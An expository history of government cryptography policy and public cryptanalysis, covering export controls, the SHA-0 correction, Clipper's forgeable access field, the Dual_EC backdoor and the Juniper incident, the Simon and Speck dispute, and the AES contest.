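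The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) had already held that source code was speech and that the arms regulations were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in December 1996. Bernstein challenged the Commerce Department's rules and won again.

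The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that a computer can't run it until another program has translated it. The court also objected to the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the outcome.

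The rules also required a license for source code on a floppy disk but not for the same code in a printed book. MIT Press had exploited this distinction by printing the code of Pretty Good Privacy, Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, in type that a scanner could read easily. The government did not challenge the book, although it had a grand jury investigate Zimmermann for over a year before it dropped the case.

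According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor later in 1999, so the case left no appellate ruling that source code is speech.

### The rules of 2000 and the keys they left behind

The government had been raising the limit on the key length of exported products in steps. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* describes one change that let companies export 56-bit products to all but seven countries after a single technical review. The change also dropped the requirement for plans to let the government recover users' keys. The Commerce Department's rules of 14 January 2000 then let companies export most commercial products with keys of any length after a review. Diffie and Landau describe these rules as the result of a long struggle between the government and the computer industry, which regarded them as a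 victory.

After the export limit ended, many web servers and browsers continued to accept the old "export-grade" encryption so that they could communicate with older software. Servers and browsers agree on a method of encryption at the start of each connection. More than a decade later, researchers demonstrated two attacks, called FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who controlled the connection could trick both ends into using export-grade encryption and then break the short keys. This could affect people with modern software who had never chosen weak encryption. The researchers proved that many connections were exposed, but not that criminals or spies had used the attacks.

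### Whether the NSA's fears came true

The NSA mainly worried that publication could lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the agency could not break, notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already had, or learn something that would help them attack American ones. The last worry was serious because cipher equipment stays in use for decades. Wallerstein reported that some American machines in service in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

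Inman later said the damage was smaller than he had expected. Other countries took up the new methods slowly, and less of their traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. Governments had not always acted on earlier warnings. When two NSA employees defected to Moscow in 1960 and named countries whose codes the agency had broken, several of those countries kept using the same codes, according to Kahn.

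Inman's experience suggests that papers alone did little harm, since a foreign ministry needed a finished product that its clerks could use correctly. But it doesn't prove that the controls were unnecessary. For years the export rules kept good products out of the mass market, which may be part of the reason adoption was slow.

The researchers answered that secrecy would leave everyone else exposed. Hellman told Stanford's lawyer in 1977 that inadequate commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. Landau writes that the Soviet Union had already used information from the Department of Agriculture's telephone calls to help it buy record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973. Inman came to agree with Hellman. After the theft of F-35 fighter design data, he told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly researchers could get good encryption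 to companies as well as government.

The researchers also argued that American rules could not bind foreigners. This was true of knowledge, since Israelis published the best-known attack on DES and a Japanese company designed a rival cipher. It was also becoming true of products. Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted some 1,952 encryption products from 33 countries. But most of the world's computers ran American software, so the 40-bit limit affected foreign users whether or not stronger products existed elsewhere. The limit depended on American companies' dominance of the software market, but it also threatened that dominance by giving foreign competitors a chance at each sale it blocked.

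## SHA and the Clipper chip: NSA designs tested by outsiders

While the export limits were in force, the NSA also designed cryptography for the American public. In 1993 the government introduced two of the agency's designs. NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) in full, but the government kept the cipher inside the Clipper chip secret. Outside researchers eventually examined both, so their results are an independent check on the NSA's design skill.

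### What a collision is

SHA is a hash function that reduces a message to a 160-bit fingerprint. There are more possible messages than fingerprints, so some messages must share a fingerprint, which is called a collision. NIST intended SHA for digital signatures, in which the sender signs the short fingerprint instead of the whole message. Someone who could find collisions could prepare two contracts with the same fingerprint, persuade a victim to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other. The makers of the spy program Flame later used a collision in MD5, an older hash function, to forge a signature.

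An attacker can look for collisions in any hash function by trying messages at random. Matching one particular 160-bit fingerprint takes about 2¹⁶⁰ tries, but finding any two messages that match takes far fewer, because each new message can match any earlier one. A list of *q* messages contains about *q*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁶⁰, so 2⁸⁰ messages give about 2¹⁵⁹ pairs and a good chance of a match. Cryptographers call this the birthday attack, because the same arithmetic makes a shared birthday likely in a group of only 23 people. A 160-bit hash function resists collisions as well as it can if no attack takes far fewer than 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) steps.

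### The one-bit rotation

NIST adopted SHA in May 1993. On 22 April 1994 NIST announced that the NSA researchers who had developed the function had found a "minor flaw" in it. According to the announcement, the function was less secure than they had thought but "still extremely reliable". In July, NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) gave the exact correction but did not explain the flaw. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1995) made the corrected function, SHA-1, the standard. Cryptographers now call the original SHA-0.

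SHA-0 processes a message in blocks of 512 bits, or 16 words of 32 bits each. It expands the 16 words to 80, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones:

*Wₜ* = *Wₜ₋₃* ⊕ *Wₜ₋₈* ⊕ *Wₜ₋₁₄* ⊕ *Wₜ₋₁₆*

It then uses the 80 words, one per step, to scramble the contents of five 32-bit registers, which produce the fingerprint. SHA-1 differs only in rotating each new word one place to the left, moving the leftmost bit to the right-hand end. A 1994 post to the cypherpunks mailing list, *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA*, pointed out that the change added one line of assembly language.

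### The attack that the rotation blocked

Four years later, Chabaud and Joux showed the probable purpose of the extra line in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. Like differential cryptanalysis, their method follows the difference between two messages through the function. A hash function has no secret key, so the attacker can choose both messages and see every step.

If the attacker flips one bit in one of the 80 words, the change enters the first register and passes through the other four in later steps. The attacker can cancel its effects by flipping one suitable bit in each of the next five words, so that after six steps the registers are the same for both messages. But the attacker can choose only the first 16 words. The expansion determines the other 64, so the flipped bits have to form a pattern that the expansion would produce.

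SHA-0 forms each new word by XORing earlier words, so each of its 32 bits depends only on the bits in the same position in those words. An attacker can therefore study one position alone, where 16 bits determine the rest and only 65,536 patterns are possible. Chabaud and Joux found that 128 of these patterns met the basic conditions, such as leaving enough steps at the end to cancel every change.

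The cancellations don't always work, because the scrambling includes additions that carry from one bit to the next and functions that don't behave like XOR. The attacker has to keep trying messages until one makes every cancellation work. Chabaud and Joux estimated that this would take about 2⁶¹ steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the birthday attack. That was still too many for them to produce a collision.

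The rotation in SHA-1 moves bits into neighboring positions, so the attacker can no longer treat each position separately. Chabaud and Joux calculated that a usable pattern would almost certainly need at least 100 initial changes, compared with 27 in SHA-0. Each change reduces the chance of success by at least a factor of four, so 100 changes reduce it by at least 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, which would make the attack far slower than the birthday attack. They concluded that the new expansion seemed designed to counter attacks like theirs.

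### How far ahead the NSA was

The close fit between the attack and the correction is good evidence that the NSA had found this attack, or one much like it, by April 1994. The NSA had presumably not found it by May 1993, when NIST issued the flawed version. The start of the NSA's lead can be dated unusually precisely because the agency announced the flaw instead of keeping it secret.

It is less clear when the lead ended. Chabaud and Joux presented their work in August 1998, four years and four months after the announcement, but they worked for a French defense laboratory, so they were not outside government. *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0*, by Wang, Yu and Yin, cites a 1997 paper in Chinese in which Xiaoyun Wang had already found the same pattern of changes and estimated that an attack would take about 2⁵⁸ steps. If the lead ended with that paper, it lasted about three years.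 The correction had also helped outsiders by showing them which part of the function to examine. Even so, the NSA's lead on DES had lasted about five times as long.

The basic design of SHA came from outside the NSA. NIST acknowledged that SHA-1 used principles similar to those of MD4, a hash function by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors. Other researchers had published attacks on MD4 and its successor MD5, but Chabaud and Joux explained that these failed against SHA because of its expansion. The NSA had therefore improved on Rivest's design in the expansion, which was also where it made its mistake.

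Joux announced the first actual collision in SHA-0 in August 2004, after a search that took about 80,000 hours of processor time. A year later, Wang and two colleagues reduced the work to 2³⁹ operations, few enough for an ordinary computer. They used patterns that earlier researchers had rejected as impossible, and adjusted the function's first 16 steps to make them work. The rotation in SHA-1 had blocked one kind of attack, but the same team also used these techniques to attack the full SHA-1, ten years after NIST had issued it.

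### Keys for the government

The Clipper chip was a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992 that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. The government worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, writes that the NSA hurriedly planned an alternative and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models.

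Clipper used Skipjack, an NSA-designed block cipher with an 80-bit key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's DES-cracking machine would have needed about 200,000 years to find a Skipjack key if it tested them as fast as it tested DES keys. Companies could also export Clipper products freely. In exchange, the government would keep a copy of a key built into every chip, an arrangement called key escrow.

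Two Clipper devices first agreed on a session key, used for one conversation only. They then had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, a string of 128 bits with three parts:

- the serial number of the sender's chip (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted with the chip's own permanent key (80 bits);
- a checksum, a short value for detecting an altered or invalid field (16 bits).

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" shared by all the chips. Investigators who had recorded a call would use the family key to decrypt the field and read the serial number. They would take the number to two federal agencies, each of which held half of that chip's permanent key. XORing the halves would give them the permanent key, which they would use to decrypt the session key and then the conversation. To stop users from leaving out the field, the chips were designed not to decrypt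 anything until they had received a valid field.

### Forging the access field

After Matt Blaze and Steve Bellovin, colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, posted a factual summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited Blaze to its headquarters. He left with prototype plug-in computer cards containing a version of the Clipper chip, and with permission to publish whatever he found.

In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) reports tests in which the chip rejected a LEAF from an earlier session and a LEAF with even one altered bit. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not check whether the LEAF really contained the session key, and it had to rely on the checksum.

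If a user submits 128 random bits as the field, the chip decrypts them with the family key into other random bits. Because the checksum is only 16 bits long, it will be right by chance about once in 65,536 tries. The user can test guesses on the sending card until it accepts one, then transmit that forgery. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so the search took about 42 minutes on average. With 60 cards working in parallel, it would take less than 45 seconds. The recipient's unmodified chip would accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally, but investigators who decrypted the field would find a random serial number and a useless key.

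Two people could avoid the search by cooperating. The sender left out the LEAF, and the recipient's card generated and loaded its own. In a common mode of encryption, this garbled only the first block, so the sender could begin with a dummy block.

Blaze acknowledged that 42 minutes was too long to wait before telephone calls, which he thought were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The delay mattered much less for email, faxes and stored files. He built a working version for encrypted files and warned that people could distribute similar software over the internet to users with no special skill.

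### Skipjack in the open

While Skipjack was secret, the public had to rely on five outside experts the government had allowed to inspect it. They included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES, and an employee of AT&T, the company making the Clipper telephone device. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) explained that they had also examined other parts of the system because its security depended on the whole. But *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) says the five mainly reviewed the NSA's own design and evaluation process, so their assurance depended heavily on the agency's work.

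The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Eight days later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* that they could break the cipher in about a million steps, or a few seconds on a personal computer, if they removed three of its 320 XOR operations. They then attacked Skipjack itself with one of its 32 rounds removed.

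This second attack uses a combination of differences that can never occur. Skipjack divides its 64-bit block into four words. If two messages differ only in the second word when they enter round 5, their fourth words must be equal after round 16. If the same messages differ only in the first word after round 28, working backward shows that their fourth words must be different after round 16. Both can't be true, so an attacker can reject any guessed key that implies this combination.

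For 31 rounds, each useful pair of messages eliminates about 2³² keys. After 2⁴⁹ pairs, about an eighth of the 2⁸⁰ possible keys remain, and the attacker tries them one by one. The attack takes about 2⁷⁸ encryptions, only a quarter of the work of trying every key, and needs over two million terabytes of memory. With all 32 rounds, each pair eliminates only about 2¹⁶ keys, and eliminating a key takes as much work as about 2,000 encryptions, while trying a key takes one encryption.

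Cryptographers disagree about what this narrow gap means. A cipher that fails with one round fewer has little protection against a slightly better attack, and cautious designers leave a larger margin. The designers of Serpent, a later cipher, thought 16 rounds were enough and used 32. But a contributor to *cryptography Digest, Vol 16, Issue 11* argued that extra rounds were a burden in a chip for real-time use, and that choosing exactly the number needed suggested great skill. To choose the number that way, the NSA would have had to know about the attack. According to *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, Schneier speculated that it did not.

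The number of rounds is weak evidence for either view. Skipjack's rounds come in four groups of eight, so the designers may have reached 32 without calculating exactly where this attack fails. But Biham and his colleagues found that groups of five would have let the impossible difference cover 27 rounds instead of 24, which suggests that the designers chose the structure carefully or were lucky. The margin was thin by the standards of open research, but the attack did not threaten anyone using the full cipher.

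### Why the access field was weaker than the cipher

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, denied that the government had overlooked the weakness, saying its researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could defeat the access feature with enough time and trouble. The designers certainly knew how many values a 16-bit checksum has. That number may have seemed large enough in a sealed telephone, because the user had no easy way to feed guesses to the chip. The plug-in card let any program on the user's computer submit guesses. A likely explanation is that the NSA reused a protocol it had designed in a hurry for telephones, without considering what connecting the chip to a computer made possible.

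If the agency did see the problem, it passed up a simple fix. One suggestion from Blaze's discussions with Bellovin was to leave 16 bits of the session key out of the field and use the space to lengthen the checksum to 32 bits. Investigators could find the missing bits by trial in a few seconds, while a forger with one card would need about five years. Blaze also understood that the NSA planned to add features to later versions to discourage his attacks, so it evidently did not consider the existing protection good enough.

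The flaw was not especially hard to find. Blaze used only the commands available to any programmer with a card, and he did not have to break Skipjack or open the chip. He credits Ken Shirriff with suggesting in an online post in January 1994 that guessing might defeat the checksum. Frankel and Yung reported further attacks on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

The NSA's mathematicians found a flaw in SHA about three years before outsiders did, but Clipper required a different kind of expertise. The agency had long experience of protecting conversations from eavesdroppers, whereas Clipper had to let the government listen even if both speakers objected. Its staff also had to anticipate what people would do with a device they controlled. The agency deserves credit for giving Blaze the cards and letting him publish, but it did so after the government had announced the system and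 AT&T had committed to a product.

Clipper would probably have failed even with a longer checksum. Blaze thought the growing database of keys would have been an attractive target for other eavesdroppers, and that buyers would not pay for a special chip when software could encrypt at almost no cost. Only AT&T ever produced a full product based on Clipper.

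## The Dual_EC random number generator and the loss of trust in NSA advice

The government announced Clipper's access feature, and buyers could refuse the chip. A decade later, the NSA gave standards bodies a random number generator called Dual_EC, whose design could give the agency similar access without users knowing. Dual_EC is the main reason many cryptographers stopped taking the agency's advice on trust.

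### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

A strong cipher gives no protection if an attacker can predict the key. Computers therefore collect a little physical randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, and stretch it with an algorithm called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. When a program needs random bits, the generator calculates a new state from the old one, then calculates an output from the new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, so the outputs must reveal nothing about it.

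Some of those outputs are public. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two sides first exchange unencrypted random numbers, then use more random numbers to agree on a secret key. If an eavesdropper could work out the generator's state from the public numbers, they could also compute the secret ones.

### Adding points on an elliptic curve

An elliptic curve is the set of points (*x*, *y*) that satisfy an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. The line through two points on the curve meets it at a third point, and the reflection of that third point across the horizontal axis is the sum of the first two. Adding a point to itself works the same way, using the tangent at that point as the line. Cryptographers do the same calculations with remainders after division by a prime, so the coordinates are whole numbers and the curve has a finite number of points.

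The point *Q* = (5, 1) lies on the small curve *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 mod 17. Adding *Q* to itself repeatedly gives 2*Q* = (6, 3), 3*Q* = (10, 6), 5*Q* = (9, 16) and 6*Q* = (16, 13).

Calculating *sQ* is quick even when *s* is enormous, because repeated doubling gives 2*Q*, 4*Q*, 8*Q* and so on. Finding *s* from *Q* and *sQ* is the elliptic curve version of the discrete logarithm problem behind Diffie-Hellman key exchange. This is easy on the small curve, but cryptographers assume that no ordinary computer can do it on P-256, a standard curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points.

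### How the backdoor works

The Dual_EC standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. If *x*( ) means the first coordinate of a point, each step works as follows:

- The generator replaces its state *s*₀ with *s*₁ = *x*(*s*₀*P*).
- It calculates *r*₁ = *x*(*s*₁*Q*), discards the first 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the rest.
- For the next output, it replaces *s*₁ with *s*₂ = *x*(*s*₁*P*).

On these curves every point is a multiple of *Q*, so some number *d* exists for which *P* = *dQ*. Finding *d* from the two points is the hard problem, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first. Someone who knows *d* can use the output to reconstruct the point *s*₁*Q* and multiply it by *d*:

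*d*(*s*₁*Q*) = *s*₁(*dQ*) = *s*₁*P*

The first coordinate of *s*₁*P* is the next state, *s*₂. The attacker never needs to know *s*₁.

On the small curve, let *d* be 3, so that *P* is (10, 6), and let the state be 6. The output is the first coordinate of 6*Q*, which is 16. The attacker puts 16 into the curve's equation as *x*, finds that *y* must be 4 or 13, and multiplies either point by 3. Both resulting points have the first coordinate 5, which is the next state. The attacker can now predict the next output, which is the first coordinate of 5*Q*, or 9.

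The real generator discards 16 bits, which the attacker also has to guess. There are 65,536 possible values, about half of which correspond to points on the curve. The attacker calculates the next output for each remaining candidate and compares it with further bytes from the victim. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, tested this with points for which they knew the secret number. They report in *On the Possibility of a Back Door* that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment.

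### How Dual_EC became a standard

NIST and the NSA worked together on random number standards, both for NIST's own use and in an American National Standards Institute (ANSI) committee that served the financial industry. The NSA contributed Dual_EC. John Kelsey was one of the two NIST authors named on NIST's version. In his later account of what went wrong, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) says that NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it.

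The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had its own draft, which did not include Dual_EC. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) recount in *Dual EC* that in 2003 the United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that contained the algorithm. In 2005 ISO adopted a standard that included Dual_EC, and NIST followed in June 2006.

By then several people had noticed the problem. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could easily calculate *d*. Johnson added that *Q* could be generated another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

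Two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom understood the Dual_EC backdoor by January 2005, when the company applied for a patent on ways to exploit it and ways to avoid it. The US Patent Office sent the application to the Defense Department, which recommended against a secrecy order. The full explanation was online by July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed.

Ferguson also warned the ANSI committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. NIST compromised by adding instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points. But the standard recommended against doing so, and only products that used the NSA's points could be certified.

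Academics found a different flaw in 2006, a slight bias in the output that would have been reason enough to reject the algorithm. NIST could have fixed it by discarding more bits from each output, which would also have closed the backdoor by leaving an attacker too many missing bits to guess. The NSA argued that the change was unnecessary, and NIST agreed.

A revision in March 2007 made the backdoor easier to use. In the 2006 version, a program could mix extra input into the state between requests, which often broke the link between an output and the next state. The revision restored the link by adding a state update at the end of each request, before the next extra input was mixed in. The update's official purpose was to protect the latest output if someone later stole the state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have given the same protection without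 helping an attacker. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, Lange noticed the change only in January 2014.

Shumow and Ferguson made the danger widely known at a conference in August 2007. They stressed they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and did not know whether the designer had the secret number. Schneier brought the warning to a larger audience that November in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the algorithm. Most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it anyway, since it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives.

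### What came out in 2013

On 5 September 2013, three news organizations reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a program called SIGINT Enabling, which aimed in part to insert "vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. The *New York Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC. In the memos, the agency called its promotion of the standard to the international group "a challenge in finesse". According to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, other leaked papers described how the agency had guided the proposal through four ISO meetings.

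Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC, and it later began removing it from the standard. More than 50 certified products turned out to include Dual_EC. It was the default in BSAFE, a software toolkit from RSA Security, which RSA's inventors had founded. On 19 September, the company warned developers not to use that default, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013).

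That December, Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA Security that made Dual_EC the preferred generator in BSAFE. Schneier, in *NSA Spying*, quotes RSA's denial that it had made a secret contract to include a "known flawed" generator. RSA said it had chosen Dual_EC in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in strengthening encryption. The report and the denial can both be true if RSA took the money without knowing about the flaw, but that would not explain why it kept Dual_EC as the default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

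In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers tested whether the attack worked on real web connections. Nobody outside the NSA knew the *d* for its points, so they replaced the points in four software libraries with their own. Using a small research cluster, they recovered the generator's state from one version of BSAFE in about two seconds, from another in up to about an hour, and from Microsoft's library in up to three hours. BSAFE also had an optional feature that made connections reveal more random data, which would have cut the attacker's guesses from about 2³¹ to about 2¹⁵. An NSA employee and an outside consultant had proposed the feature in 2008, giving "cryptographic parity" as the reason without defining it.

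### How strong the case for intent is

The public record shows that the NSA supplied Dual_EC, generated its points in secret, discouraged discussion of a safer way to choose *Q* and resisted a fix for the bias. The evidence that it did these things to create a backdoor comes mainly from the leaked documents, which the NSA does not authenticate. Nobody has published *d* or proved that the agency kept it, and no public evidence shows that the NSA used it to read a particular message.

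*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), from the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, contains reports by experts who studied the case for NIST and disagreed about what the evidence showed. Edward Felten of Princeton University thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either NIST or the NSA had deliberately tried to undermine the algorithm. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, concluded that NIST had been negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit.

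Felten's view of the NSA is more convincing. An innocent explanation has to account for the secrecy about *Q* when a harmless method was available, and for a program whose stated aims matched what happened. The evidence suggests that NIST was wrong to trust the NSA, but Felten thought NIST's staff had believed in good faith that there was no backdoor.

### The intruder at Juniper

Dual_EC shows a weakness in the argument, sometimes made by defenders of government access, that a backdoor is safe if only the government can open it. Dual_EC seemed to meet that condition, since an outsider would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find the NSA's *d*. But someone who can change *Q* can replace it with one whose *d* they already know.

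In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in the software of its NetScreen devices, which companies used to encrypt traffic between offices. The devices used Dual_EC with a *Q* different from the NSA's. An intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012, and anyone who knew the matching *d* could decrypt recorded traffic. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, who ran a German security firm, found that Juniper's repair had restored an earlier value of *Q*, CIO reported.

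The intruder changed only a few constants, and the change went unnoticed for about three years. Juniper had already installed an algorithm that a different *Q* would turn into a backdoor, so the intruder did not have to design one or hide new code for it. Juniper did not say who was responsible. The case shows that when an algorithm's design allows for a secret key, another party can substitute its own, though it does not show that the NSA's key leaked.

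### Why NIST deferred to the NSA

Federal law required NIST to consult the NSA, which made sense because the agency had far more cryptographers. But no one at NIST specialized in elliptic curves. Its staff concentrated on the generators they had designed and left Dual_EC to the NSA. In notes on an internal draft, Kelsey asked "one of the NSA guys" to check the section on Dual_EC's security because he had reached the limit of his competence.

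NIST therefore relied on the NSA most for the advice it was least able to check, and the NSA's codebreaking mission gave the agency a motive to mislead. That conflict of interest had existed since DES, but in the 1970s the standards bureau could at least publish the cipher for outsiders to test. Publishing Dual_EC showed outsiders the algorithm but not where its points came from.

The NSA had no great lead over outside cryptographers on Dual_EC. Certicom's researchers described the backdoor within about two years of the algorithm's appearance in the draft standards, and academics found the bias before NIST published its standard. NIST kept the algorithm anyway because the NSA's technical reputation gave the agency's assurances more weight than outside objections.

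A NIST official told the reviewers that the staff had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" The staff should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. Felten suggested that NIST could have chosen new points in a public ceremony by a method anyone could check. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to reject the NSA's advice. According to Kelsey, NIST decided to name NSA coauthors in future and to require public analysis of any algorithm from the agency, but he doubted that new procedures alone would prevent another Dual_EC.

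The review was limited because the NSA sent nobody to the main meeting and was still vetting its correspondence with NIST for release when the experts began work.

### The defense that the NSA usually helped

Felten acknowledged that the NSA had strengthened standards before, as with the S-boxes of DES and the correction to SHA. The 15 elliptic curves it generated, which NIST recommends for digital signatures and key exchange, are harder to judge. For the curves that had to look random, the agency chose starting numbers called seeds, and the hash function SHA-1 turned each seed into a curve. This kept the agency from picking a particular curve directly. But Felten explained that if the NSA knew a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have tried about a million seeds until it got a weak curve. NIST told the reviewers that researchers knew of no class of weak curves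 large enough to make this practical, and Preneel reported that most experts believed the curves had no backdoor. However, nobody outside the agency can check how it chose the seeds.

Richard "Dickie" George, the NSA official who had described the changes to the S-boxes, also defended Dual_EC. In a 2014 talk he said that the NSA wanted the algorithm for its own use, that it was too ugly and slow for anyone else to adopt, and that other users were free to choose their own points. Bernstein and colleagues note that he did not address the certification rule, which required the NSA's points, or the reported payment to RSA Security. He also said that no critic had generated new points and shown that the attack worked in real life, although the researchers who attacked the four libraries had posted their results a month earlier.

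The NSA did strengthen some designs, but that is compatible with a policy of leaving only the weaknesses it expected to exploit better than anyone else. The short DES key, Clipper's stored keys and Dual_EC all fit that pattern. Apart from its bias, Dual_EC was safe against anyone who did not know *d*. Users therefore could not judge from the NSA's good record on S-boxes and hash functions whether its next design was safe, unless outsiders could check the parts that affected security.

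### Simon and Speck

In 2013, the year of the Snowden disclosures, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two block ciphers designed for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to ISO in 2014, and experts from several countries objected. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." A German delegate asked how the public could rely on ciphers from a source that had recently compromised ISO standards.

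Some critics objected, for reasons unrelated to Snowden, that the NSA had published the ciphers without explaining how it had chosen the number of rounds or which attacks it had tried. The agency produced a 22-page explanation in 2017, but critics complained that the part on security mostly cited other people's published work. The designers would not say whether the agency knew of any unpublished attacks, much as Coppersmith had declined to answer the same question about DES. In *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco* (2018), Ashur and Luykx, who took part in the discussions, accuse the NSA of systematically refusing to explain its design decisions.

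The ciphers had supporters too. Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, noted that nobody had broken them, but said that after Dual_EC, trust in US government participants was "non-existent". The NSA told Reuters that it firmly believed the ciphers were secure. It agreed to drop the smaller and weaker versions, and two ballots ended within a vote of the two-thirds majority the proposal needed, one just below it and one just above. Support then slipped again. In April 2018, eight of the 16 countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

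The working group said that its decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. If the ciphers were secure, distrust deprived ISO of two efficient designs. But Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, said there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed them, since similar ciphers already existed. The delegates could therefore reject them without losing much.

ISO did accept the ciphers for use in radio-frequency identification tags, the small chips that track goods in warehouses. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* announced that in November 2018 ISO had published separate standards for this use.

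## How far ahead the agencies stayed after 2000: AES, Flame and Logjam

When ISO's delegates rejected Simon and Speck, much of the world already relied on AES, a block cipher the NSA had not designed. NIST chose it in an open contest that began in 1997 and showed how much cryptographers outside the agencies knew by then. Evidence about what the agencies knew after 2000 is scarcer, and most of it comes from the Snowden documents and Flame, a spy program discovered in 2012.

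### An open contest for a new cipher

According to Smid's *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021), a history by the official who led the work, the Clipper chip had shown that another cipher designed and evaluated by the government would struggle to win acceptance. NIST therefore invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher and to attack the other entries. It had no money to pay for either, so it could offer only the honor of winning and good subjects for research papers.

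The NSA decided not to enter the AES competition. If it won, outsiders would suspect the contest was rigged, and if it lost, its staff might be angry and embarrassed. NIST also worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in one of the entries, forcing NIST to reject that entry without saying why. The two agencies discussed this problem and found no good solution, but the NSA never made such a report. Either it found no serious weakness that outsiders had missed, or it found one and kept quiet.

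Fifteen complete entries arrived from 12 countries. Some came from companies, including IBM, Deutsche Telekom and NTT, and others from academics. Eli Biham helped design Serpent, and Bruce Schneier Twofish. Biham had earlier helped rediscover differential cryptanalysis.

Cryptographers began proposing attacks at the first AES conference, in August 1998, while the designers were still presenting their ciphers. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) lists major attacks on five entries. An attacker with about 8.6 billion known blocks of text could break Deutsche Telekom's cipher, MAGENTA, in 2⁹⁷ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. In the Hasty Pudding Cipher, an American entry, one key in 256 had about a billion equivalent keys. Most of these attacks were far from practical, but the five ciphers were also among the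 slowest, and NIST dropped them all.

*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) records that nobody had reported an attack on the full version of any of NIST's five finalists, only on simplified versions. The Belgian finalist, Rijndael, has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. One attack worked on eight rounds, but it needed the encryption of almost every possible 128-bit block under the same key. An attack on nine rounds needed encryptions under the secret key and 255 others, each related to it in a way the attacker had chosen.

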